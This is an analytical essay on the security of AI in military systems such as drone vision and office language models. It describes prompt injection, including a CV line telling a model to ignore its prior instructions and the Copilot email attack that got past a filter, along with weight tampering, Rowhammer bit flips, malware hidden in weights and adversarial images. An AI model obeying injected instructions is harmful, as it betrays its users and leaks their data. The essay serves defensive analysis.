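A plain file of weights contains no instructions, so the processor reads the numbers but never executes them. In an ordinary image-recognition network, the runtime also performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every frame, and only the numbers change, whether the picture shows an empty road or a column of tanks.

An object-detection network has an advantage over a conventional program that reads messages. The conventional program takes different branches depending on the message, and an attacker can look for a branch that nobody tested. A picture cannot make the network run other parts of the software, such as code that deletes a file or opens a connection. At worst, an attacker can use a picture to make the network output the wrong boxes, labels and scores.

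The advantage applies only to the network's arithmetic, because the example drone's runtime and the steps before and after recognition are hand-written code, with branches like any other code. Some formats for storing models can also contain executable code along with the weights.

The absence of instructions also doesn't protect the weights. An artillery computer may calculate its aim from stored firing tables, which, like weights, are only numbers. Anyone who alters a number in the table can make the shells miss without changing any instructions. Weights are open to the same kind of interference, though in practice its success depends on whether the attacker knows what to change.

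### Changing what nobody understands

Kraft writes that no human can understand a network "well enough to alter in order to obtain a malicious desired outcome". People generally can't read a large network and predict the effect of each weight, and even the developers may not know what their network has learned. Marks mentions a network trained to tell wolves from dogs that turned out to recognise wolves by the snow in the background.

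But a training program set the weights, because nobody understood them well enough to write them by hand. An attacker who has a copy of the network can run the same kind of program with his own labels. If he labels every picture of one vehicle as "nothing", the error figure rises whenever the network detects that vehicle, so training moves the weights towards missing it. He needs suitable pictures and has to know what result he wants, but he doesn't have to know what any weight does. Kraft's transplant depends on this, and altering a few weights is sometimes enough.

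Researchers can also make some changes more directly. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They needed research into where such a model stores facts, and their result doesn't mean that anyone can make an arbitrary change to any model.

The premise is weakest for the small networks on drones. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian companies training small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips and the companies can retrain them quickly. An enemy with a copy of such a model can also retrain it quickly. An attacker would need much more computing power to retrain a very large language model, though still far less than it took to train the model from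 scratch.

Getting the copy is the harder part. Sherman and Jordan-Zoob warn in *Hands-Off Weaponry Requires Hands-On Planning* that hackers can already reverse-engineer machine-learning models, or work out how they function without the original plans. Ukrainian developers seem to share the concern. According to CSIS, Russia can copy drone hardware within weeks, and the developers encrypt the onboard software to slow its copying. They mainly want to stop Russia from building an equivalent, rather than from altering Ukrainian drones, but they would have less reason to encrypt the software if opacity alone kept a network's contents safe.

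The premise still applies to one kind of intruder. Someone who can overwrite part of the stored model, but has no copy to practise on and no pictures to train with, may be limited to random damage, which can break the drone's vision but not in a way he chooses.

### How different two networks are

Two networks trained for the same job rarely have the same weights, even with the same structure and training images, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. An attacker who has found a useful change to one network's weights therefore can't simply copy it into another network.

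Different weights can nevertheless produce the same behaviour. Suppose that one layer of a network has 64 units. Anyone can rearrange those units, and rearrange the connections to the next layer to match, without altering the output for any picture. The units have

$$64! \approx 1.3 \times 10^{89}$$

possible orders, which means that number of ways to arrange the weights of what is in effect one network. An enemy who wants to edit the file has to deal with these differences. An enemy who shows the network a misleading picture doesn't, and pictures that fool one network often fool others trained for the same task.

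Armies also give up much of the variety that training could provide when they load one frozen model onto a whole fleet. An attack that works on one drone should work on all of them. The modules CSIS describes fit many kinds of machine, from small attack drones to gun turrets on ground vehicles. Sharing modules saves money, but it can put the same software, with the same faults, into equipment that looks unrelated.

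Separate manufacturers may also start from the same models. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's finding that Ukraine retrains publicly available AI models on its own combat data. Retraining changes the weights, but the network normally keeps its structure, and the early layers may change little. An enemy can download the public original and study it before capturing a drone. He still won't know everything about the retrained version, and much of the difference may be due to combat data that Ukraine keeps private.

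An army could make this premise more accurate by training several different networks and spreading them across its drones. It would then have to test and maintain each one, and an input that fools one network might still fool the others. Commercial language models vary even less, because a few companies supply them to very large numbers of customers. An attacker can often practise on the same model, or a closely related one, by opening an ordinary account.

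### Giving orders to a network

The example drone's network can't follow commands. If someone paints "report no vehicles" on the roof of a truck, the network processes the letters as a pattern of light and dark, because it has not learned to connect them with a command. The paint may change the score, but so might a row of stripes. Sherman and Jordan-Zoob use the word "injection" for malicious data that disrupts a network. This happens to classifiers, but the data works by deceiving the network, not by giving it a command. They also imagine militias tricking bombs into detonating themselves. Whether a wrong label could do that would depend on how the weapon's other software uses the label.

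Language models are different because they learn to follow written instructions. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction and acts on it. The attacker is then giving orders to a network, and he may not have to break into anything to do so.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the Centre, explains how prompt injection differs from an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website inserts visitors' form entries directly into SQL commands, so if a visitor enters SQL instead of a name, the database may run it.

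Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains. After years of break-ins, SQL injection is now rare in websites.

A language model has no such gap to fill. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token:

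$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

The owner's instructions and the stranger's document both go into the sequence $t_1$ to $t_n$. The calculation doesn't mark which tokens are instructions and which are only material to read. David C gives the example of a recruiter who tells a model to judge whether job applications meet the requirements. An applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him, and the model may do so.

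Developers can train a model to prioritize its owner's instructions, mark which passages are data, or check text for suspicious content before the model reads it. David C accepts that some of these methods make attacks harder, but he argues that they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not contain. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He concludes from how these models work, not from an experiment, that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. A different design might one day separate instructions from data. Until then, he recommends that designers assume the model can be misled and use ordinary code to limit what it can do. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should not be able to use tools that those strangers would not be allowed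 to use.

In 2025, the security company Aim Security demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant built on language models. The attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, which the recipient doesn't have to open. When the recipient later asks Copilot a question, the software could retrieve the email along with other documents, and the model could follow the instructions and pass private information to the attacker. The email's wording got past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch this kind of message. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

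### Language models in military offices

The Pentagon has been giving many people access to language models. Maven includes one, and in December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to its staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. There seems to be no public case of an enemy using prompt injection against a military system, though armed forces would have good reason to keep one secret.

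Intelligence work gives attackers an obvious opening, because analysts need to read what the enemy writes. CSIS mentions Griselda, a Ukrainian tool that extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications. If such a tool used a language model, a Russian soldier who suspected someone was listening could put instructions to the model in his messages. He would not need a password or a programmer, but he would have to guess how the tool worked, and he might never learn whether he had succeeded.

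The damage would depend on what the software lets the model do. A model that can only write summaries might leave out a tank battalion, but an analyst could notice the omission by reading the original messages. A model that can search classified files and send emails could do far more harm. A closed network would prevent the theft in the Copilot example if the assistant had no route to the attacker's computer. It would not prevent a false summary, because the enemy's text arrives in the intelligence that the network is meant to process.

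Conventional software can restrict a language model's permissions, record what it does and require a person to approve important actions. David C also recommends watching for failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries. These measures limit the effects of an attack on the model, but they make its security depend on the hand-written code around it.

### Finishing an attack after the radio link fails

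The best practical support for the claim comes from drones that can reach a target without a radio link. The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from its camera and steers by radio. If a jammer drowns out the radio signal, the drone goes off course. The newsletter Trench Art reports that Jajcay, a drone operator who had been deployed, described standard FPVs as highly susceptible to jamming.

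Onboard guidance takes over some of the pilot's work. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes an add-on module, sometimes consisting of a camera and a chip, that mainly helps an FPV drone navigate and fly the last stretch to its target. Resilience Media calls software that keeps following a chosen object after the pilot loses the signal pixel-lock, much as the Lupynis followed the car. Bondar's report puts the average range of target recognition in combat at about one kilometre, up from 300 metres. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers that kilometre in 36 seconds. A small jammer that protects only the few hundred metres around a vehicle may therefore take effect after the drone no longer needs its pilot.

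The most widely quoted success rates come from the same report. It says that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. These two statements fit together. If each drone succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number needed for one success is

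$$\frac{1}{p}$$

which gives five to ten drones at the old rates and about 1.3 to 1.4 at the new ones. The second statement may be no more than the first in another form, so it doesn't add much evidence.

A large improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good results. It counts a strike as accurate if it lands within a "reasonable radius", not on a particular point of the target. It also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, although a rise from 15 to 75 percent would be fivefold. Better resistance to jamming explains only part of the gain, because the software also helps unskilled pilots. The published figures don't come from a controlled test of drones with and without the module against similar targets under similar jamming.

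These drones were also still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built.

By 2026 Ukraine was using onboard guidance at longer distances. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the US-developed Hornet as one of a class of attack drones that have a range of 30 to 200 kilometres and that AI guidance makes much more resistant to jamming. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, who says that developers trained the Hornet's system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. He says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of the drones towards a rough area and use AI to direct them onto targets as they find them. RSIS reports that, by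 analysts' assessment, intermediate-range drones made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. This suggests the weapons work under wartime conditions, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number of launches.

Trench Art concludes that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. That somewhat overstates the evidence, but AI guidance does protect against jamming. It does so by working without the radio, not because anything in the weights resists malware. Pixel-lock gives the same benefit and does not necessarily require a trained network. War Room (2025), a publication of the US Army War College, points out that both sides also adopted fibre-optic cables to get round jamming. The cable lets the pilot keep control without any learned component, although the drone has to carry it and both sides are working on countermeasures.

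A learned system does make some hacking harder when it lets an army remove the radio from a drone. A drone without a receiver can't accept forged commands in flight. Removing the radio also removes the control signals, which Marks notes an enemy can use to locate and destroy the control centre. Malware could still reach the drone before launch, and the enemy can still change what its camera sees. Bondar reports that AI-powered software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive people, but also that it has trouble tracking camouflaged targets and needs constant updates as the enemy adapts.

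The drone's own side also loses contact with it. A specialist told UNN that a drone sent to fly 200 kilometres by itself could suffer a system error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He expects drones to still need operators for at least the medium term, if only to guide them to the right area before they start looking for a target.

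## Tampering with the stored model and the computer that runs it

An attacker who has reached the computer that holds a model may not need to alter the model. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2020) argues that attackers will mostly get into learned systems through their conventional parts. He mentions two well-known experiments, one in which a network mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a gun from every angle, and another in which a few stickers made a network read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Schneier points out that somebody who broke into the computer could just swap the labels "gun" and "turtle", or "stop" and "45".

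Kraft calls this attack paraphasia. It takes very little knowledge and no pictures, and it would work even on a network immune to stickers. But a technician who shows the drone a photograph of a known tank before launch will probably catch the swap, and can repair it by restoring the file.

Schneier bases his prediction on the history of encryption. Mathematicians have broken many ciphers on paper, but real attackers usually bypass the cipher and break into the computer that runs it. He expects that an attacker who could reconstruct a model by sending it thousands of queries will likewise find it easier to hack the computer and copy the file. But he thinks attacking a model through its inputs is safer than breaking in, because the attacker uses the system as its owner intended, and that it might work against many systems at once.

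The argument assumes that the computer is connected to the internet, so it applies better to an office system than to a drone flying without an antenna.

### What real attackers do

Much academic research on attacking models uses gradients, the rates of change in the error $L$ that training uses to adjust the weights. An attacker can instead calculate the gradient for a picture's pixels, $\partial L / \partial x$, and alter the picture in the direction that raises the error. This produces an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gets it wrong.

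Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that anyone outside research does this. They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

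Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The researchers conclude that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against elaborate ones.

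The finding supports Schneier, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Victims may not recognise adversarial examples, and a state attacking an air-defence network can spend far more than someone phishing for passwords.

The finding may also not carry over to weapons. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, explains that gradient attacks are impractical there because the attacker has no copy of the model and its owner doesn't let outsiders query it. An army that has shot down a drone, however, may well have a copy of its model.

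### Flaws in the runtime

The runtime, the software that runs the model, can have the same faults as any other hand-written program. On a server with many users, it also has to accept requests over a network, so an attacker may be able to exploit those faults by sending it a malicious request.

In August 2025 the security company Wiz described a chain of flaws in Triton Inference Server, Nvidia's widely used program for running models on servers. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and a function for passing data quickly did not check whether the area a user named belonged to that user. Together the flaws could let an outsider without a password read and change the server's internal data and eventually run their own code. The attacker could then copy the models, alter their answers or move on to other computers. Nvidia fixed the flaws in a new version. Neither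 mistake involved weights or training, and both could occur in server software that has nothing to do with AI.

Other flaws come from keeping old files usable. Smith and Ingram describe one in Keras, a popular library for building and running networks. Its model files could include small custom functions, so opening a file could run code an attacker had put there. The developers added a safe mode to block this, but Keras still opened files from older versions without it, so an attacker could bypass it by supplying a file in the old format. An intruder who can only replace a model file could use such a flaw to take over the program that opens it.

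These faults and their repairs are conventional, but the owner of a learned system has one more large program to patch, the model's runtime. If the runtime is inside a weapon, its patches wait in the same queue as the weapon's other patches.

### The Army's memo on its new command network

Sometimes a system gives ordinary users so much access that an intruder doesn't need a flaw in the code. The US Army found this problem in an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that collects data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles and displays it to commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

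Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, assessed its security in an internal memo dated 5 September 2025. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote, and added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carries a Reuters report on the memo, states that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws still to be examined. Chiulli judged that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could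 gain lasting, undetectable access.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, but the memo covered the whole prototype, including other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army and the contractor sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and "put mitigations in place", according to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025). A mitigation doesn't necessarily remove a risk, so Garciga's statement is weaker than the headline's claim that the risks were resolved.

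By August 2026, Army officials were telling reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the network, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The network then had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. During a recent test, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in one of them and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. In September the Army began installing the prototype at III Armored Corps, the first unit to replace an older network with it under a new fielding process, according to DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). The improvements are plausible and address several of the memo's complaints, but the public account of them comes from the Army itself.

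The published parts of the memo don't cover weights, but these weaknesses would help an attacker who wants to change a model's labels, its filtering rule or the model file itself. A missing log is especially harmful with a learned system. If an image-recognition program starts missing tanks, its operators have to work out whether somebody changed it or the enemy has new camouflage, and without a log they can't check who opened the file.

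### Replacing and editing the weights

An intruder who can write to the drone's storage can replace the whole model with one he has trained, which Kraft calls a transplant. The new model has to accept pictures of the same size and produce output in the same form; otherwise the runtime will reject it or crash.

Editing the existing weights can be quicker and harder to notice. Smith and Ingram cite work by Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, who in 2023 altered face-recognition networks by calculating changes to the weights, without further training. They changed a small fraction of the weights so that the system took two photographs of one chosen person for two different people. Its decisions about everyone else barely changed, so a general accuracy test would have missed the alteration unless it included the chosen person. The calculation depends on how face-recognition networks compare pictures,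 so it doesn't transfer directly to a network that finds trucks. But the work shows that an edit to a network can be small, precise and planned in advance, even when nobody can read the network.

A cryptographic fingerprint shows whether a model file has been replaced or edited, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. But an intruder who controls the computer may also be able to replace the stored fingerprint or the program that checks the file against it. Engineers can prevent this by having a separate chip check the software as the drone starts. They also use this method for conventional firmware, and it works equally well for instructions and weights.

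### One flipped bit

The smallest possible change to a model is a single bit, a binary digit that is either 0 or 1. A computer usually stores a signed 8-bit weight as eight bits, $b_7$ to $b_0$, with the value

$$w = -128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + 16\,b_4 + 8\,b_3 + 4\,b_2 + 2\,b_1 + b_0$$

A weight of +12 is stored as 00001100, which is 8 + 4. Flipping the first bit gives 10001100, which the computer reads as −128 + 8 + 4 = −116, while flipping the last bit only changes the weight to 13.

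Suppose the runtime multiplies each stored number by 0.01 to get the real weight, so the flip changes the weight from 0.12 to −1.16. Suppose also that this weight's input is 2 and the other terms in the unit's sum come to 1.5. Before the flip, the unit's output was 0.24 + 1.5 = 1.74. Afterwards the sum is −2.32 + 1.5 = −0.82, and the unit outputs zero because it replaces negative sums with zero. In a network with thousands of units, a change in one unit's output often makes little difference.

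The damage can be far greater if the model stores its weights as 16-bit decimals. This format resembles scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent $e$ and ten for a fraction $f$:

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to $e$, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Every weight smaller than 1 has a 0 in that position, including nearly all the weights in a typical image-recognition network. The enlarged weight can dominate its layer's output, leaving later layers with meaningless input.

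### Experiments with flipped bits

In 2019 Adnan Rakin and colleagues simulated such an attack on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with 8-bit weights. Their program used gradients to find the most damaging bits to flip. Flipping 13 of the network's 93 million bits reduced accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, which is no better than guessing at random among the test's 1,000 categories. When they flipped 100 bits at random, accuracy fell by less than one percent. An attacker without a copy of the network would therefore have achieved almost nothing with 13 flips, which supports Kraft's view of opacity in this one situation.

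The simulation left open how an attacker could flip a bit in a running computer without permission to write to its memory. One way is an attack called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. If a program rapidly reads one row many thousands of times, charge can leak from a neighbouring row until a bit there flips. The program never writes to the row it changes, so the usual limits on where it may write don't stop it.

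Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, did this on an Nvidia A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) that workstations and cloud servers use for running models. They searched four sections of its memory, taking about 30 hours on each, and found eight bits that they could flip. They then arranged for a victim's network to be stored over one of those bits, and tried 50 placements so that the flip hit a different weight each time. In the worst of the 50 attempts on ResNet-50, with 16-bit weights, one flip cut accuracy from 80.26 to 0.08 percent. The attack did similar damage to four other networks. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 percent of a network's accuracy. The damage depended on the bit's position within the weight, and a flip in the fraction changed ResNet-50's accuracy by at most 0.02 points. The team found no flips on two other Nvidia processors it tested.

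The A6000 has an error-correcting code as a defence. It stores extra bits with the data, which let it repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. The code was off in the 2025 experiments. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on would stop their attack but slow machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. Nvidia recommended turning it on.

A year later this advice was no longer enough. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, timed their reads better and got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia GPU models, compared with 16 in the first attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same group. Two flips cause an error that the code can detect but not repair, and the processor stops until somebody resets it. This happened about once an hour on an A6000 with error correction on. Three flips can make the code "correct" the data to a wrong value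 without any warning.

The researchers also used bit flips to alter the tables that record which program may use which part of memory. This gave an ordinary user administrator control of the whole computer, again with error correction on. An attacker with that control can replace the model file instead of damaging its weights one bit at a time. The researchers told Nvidia in April 2026, and the company asked them to wait until late August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

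| Experiment | Model | Flips | Accuracy before and after | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, simulated | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 13 chosen | 69.8% → 0.1% | Copy of the weights, sample pictures and a way to flip chosen bits |
| The same, at random | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 100 | Loss below 1% | A way to flip bits |
| *GPUHammer*, top exponent bit | ResNet-50, 16-bit | 1 | 80.26% → 0.08% | Own program on the victim's GPU, error correction off |
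| *GPUHammer*, fraction bit | ResNet-50, 16-bit | 1 | 80.26% → 80.24% | The same |
| *GPUThor* | None; crashes and takeover of the computer | Two or three in one group | Not applicable | Own program on the GPU, even with error correction on |

Rowhammer threatens shared servers more than drones. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the processor that holds the model, as a customer of a shared cloud service can. If a military data centre lets several units or contractors share processors, a dishonest user or one stolen account might be enough. A drone's computer runs only its owner's programs, and an intruder who got a program onto it would usually have easier ways to do harm. The 8-bit weights common on small computers are also less vulnerable to flipped bits than 16-bit ones.

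A bit flipped in working memory is hard to investigate because the stored file remains intact, so its fingerprint still matches, and the fault disappears when the computer reloads the model. Reloading is also an easy repair, if the operators realise they need one. They will notice if a network suddenly gets almost everything wrong, though perhaps too late for the mission it was meant to support.

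Flipped bits can also compromise conventional electronics. Researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory, and later attacks used it to take over machines that held no model. A flip in an artillery computer's firing table could move the aim by a kilometre or by a centimetre, depending on the bit. A model adds a very large target, because it keeps tens of millions of weights in memory, and in some formats a flip in almost any of them can be disastrous.

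### Malware hidden inside weights

Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. The first byte of a four-byte (32-bit) weight determines its sign and rough size, and the other three mostly hold finer detail, which the network often doesn't need. In 2021 Zhi Wang and colleagues replaced those three bytes with malware in an experiment they called EvilModel. They put 36.9 megabytes of malware into AlexNet, an older image-recognition network whose file is 178 megabytes, and the network's accuracy fell by less than one percent. The antivirus programs on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many scanners, detected nothing suspicious.

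Malware hidden in a model's weights cannot run by itself, because the processor never executes weights. A separate program on the same computer has to extract the pieces from the right places, put them in order and run the result. By contrast, the code in infected files from public model libraries can run as soon as somebody opens them.

The attacker must therefore already have a small program running on the computer. Hiding a much larger program in the model's weights helps him get it past a scanner, which could be useful on a closed network where new models arrive regularly but other files are inspected thoroughly. Photographs can hide code in the same way, so a learned system is unusual here only because its files are so large and nobody can tell by looking at a weight whether it is correct.

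A small drone offers less room. If its model has five million 8-bit weights and the attacker uses only the last bit of each, he can hide

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{8} = 625{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

which is still enough for a small malicious program. However, he has to insert it after the engineers have compressed the model. Converting the weights from 32 bits to 8 throws away most of the fine detail, and anything hidden there goes with it.

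### Stealing the model

Stealing the model doesn't change the drone's behaviour, so the owner may never find out. An enemy who recovers a drone can remove its storage and copy the model file if it isn't encrypted. The Russian drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia had no such protection. Encryption makes copying the model harder, but the runtime can't normally compute with encrypted weights. The drone has to decrypt them before use, so it must carry the key or receive it before take-off.

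An attacker who has the hardware can try to read the weights while they are unencrypted. Smith and Ingram cite the Hermes attack, a 2021 experiment in which researchers with physical access to a computer recorded the unencrypted traffic between its main processor and its GPU and recovered the entire model. Many small drone computers combine the two processors on one chip, so they lack that connection. An army can also keep the decryption key only in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. If a crash cuts the power, the enemy is left with a file he can't read, but he could still extract the key from a drone that lands intact with its power on.

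An enemy who has the model can use gradient attacks, which are impractical for ordinary criminals because they don't have it. He can calculate which patterns of paint would make the network miss a truck, and test thousands of them on his own computer without alerting anyone. If he also has the list of labels, he can see which vehicles the drone was never trained to recognise. He can put the model into his own drones, the risk that worried the Ukrainian developers interviewed for the CSIS report. He may also learn something about the training pictures. Smith and Ingram describe experiments in which researchers reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. It is uncertain whether anyone could do this well enough with a military model to reveal, say, which bases a satellite had photographed.

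Before the attacker can use what he has learned against other drones, he still has to get his paint in front of their cameras or break into the network that distributes their models.

A captured radio poses a similar problem, since the enemy can study its code for flaws and read any keys inside. The owner can make the stolen keys useless by issuing new ones, often within hours, but there is no equally quick fix for a stolen model. A model retrained on much the same pictures will probably share some of the old one's mistakes, so the enemy can look for patterns that fool it by starting with those that fooled the stolen copy.

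## Deceiving the model through its sensors

An enemy can make the example drone miss a truck without entering its computer, by changing what its camera records. The runtime then performs the correct calculation with the correct weights but produces a wrong answer. A malware scan, a check of the model file's fingerprint, and the file-access log would all show nothing wrong. Enemies can deceive conventional sensors too, so the comparison depends on how often such tricks work outside a laboratory and what the owner can do about them.

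### Small changes to many pixels

In a picture file, the change can be too small for people to notice. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, gave a common image-recognition network a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown University building, which it labelled a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. He then altered many of the pixels very slightly. The picture looked the same to people, but the network now labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack needed no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

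Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple recipe for such changes, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, written as a list of pixel numbers, and $x'$ is the altered one. $L$ is the error that training is meant to reduce, and it depends on the weights $w$, the picture $x$ and the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 if the error would rise, −1 if it would fall, and 0 if it would not change. $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to each pixel.

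A network with a single layer is enough to show why this works. Suppose it judges whether a picture of 100 by 100 pixels shows a truck, and each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the 10,000 pixel numbers by their weights, adds everything up to get a score $s$, and turns the score into a probability $p$:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A score of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, each by 0.02. That is about five of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital picture. If the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, is 0.01, the changes together lower the score by

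$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$$

The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.38, although no pixel has changed much.

Random changes of the same size would barely move the score, because about half would raise it and half would lower it. If every weight had a size of 0.01, random changes would typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's effect. A network can therefore work well despite normal camera noise, pass thousands of ordinary tests, and still be easy to fool on purpose.

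The example drone's filtering rule also makes the attack easier. The rule discards every box with a confidence below 0.8, so the attacker only has to lower the score from 1.5 to about 1.39. He can do that by changing fewer than a third of the pixels by one step of brightness each. But this truck was a borderline case. If the network had been 99 percent sure of it, he would have had to change every pixel by about eight steps.

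Real networks have many layers and are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave almost linearly around any given picture, which would explain why such a crude method works on them. In one of their tests, a network misread 89.4 percent of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the explanation and found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above shows how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

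Cameras are a particularly good target because they supply the model with so many numbers. Lohn notes that models with few inputs are often more robust, since the attacker has fewer values to change. Battista Biggio, who studies such attacks at the University of Cagliari, told Communications of the ACM that an attacker can change pixels more or less freely, but can't do the same with the bytes of a malicious program to get it past a detector, because the bytes have specific meanings.

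### Attacks without a copy of the model

An attacker needs the network's weights to calculate the gradient. Without them, he can send the model many altered pictures and keep the changes that lower its score. This method works well against an online service that anyone can query, but poorly against the example drone, because the drone sends its output only to its operator and an enemy on the ground could make only a few observations per flight.

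A more practical approach is to download or train a similar network, design the attack on that, and hope the attack also works on the drone. Researchers call this transfer. It often succeeds because, as Biggio explains, different networks tend to learn the same correlations from the data. For example, if most of the trucks in two sets of training pictures are on roads, both networks may rely partly on the road to recognize a truck. Networks trained on the same public pictures are even more likely to share mistakes.

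An attack designed against one model usually works less well against another. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested hull patterns meant to hide uncrewed boats from camera-based detectors. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the pattern hid the boat from a small detector in 6 of 33 images (18 percent) and from a large one in 8 of 35 (23 percent). Against a detector with a different architecture that had not been used to design the pattern, the rate was 5 to 8 percent. The samples are small, but the drop fits other results.

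Causing a particular mistake this way is also harder. Lohn expects that his altered photograph would make many other networks mislabel Healy Hall, though not necessarily as a triceratops. The hull patterns never made a detector classify a hostile boat as a fishing or pleasure boat, even when they were designed with full knowledge of the model.

An enemy who has copied the model from a captured drone doesn't have to rely on transfer.

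### From pixels to paint

An enemy beside a road can't directly set the pixel values in a drone's image. He can only paint or cover things and hope that roughly the right values reach the network. Most researchers therefore study patches, which are printed patterns of limited size. A patch can be as conspicuous as its designer likes, because it has to work under many conditions he doesn't control.

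Printing dulls the colours of an adversarial patch. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which came out on average 46 percent less vivid than intended. Patches designed within the printable colours worked better than unrestricted patches against some networks and worse against others.

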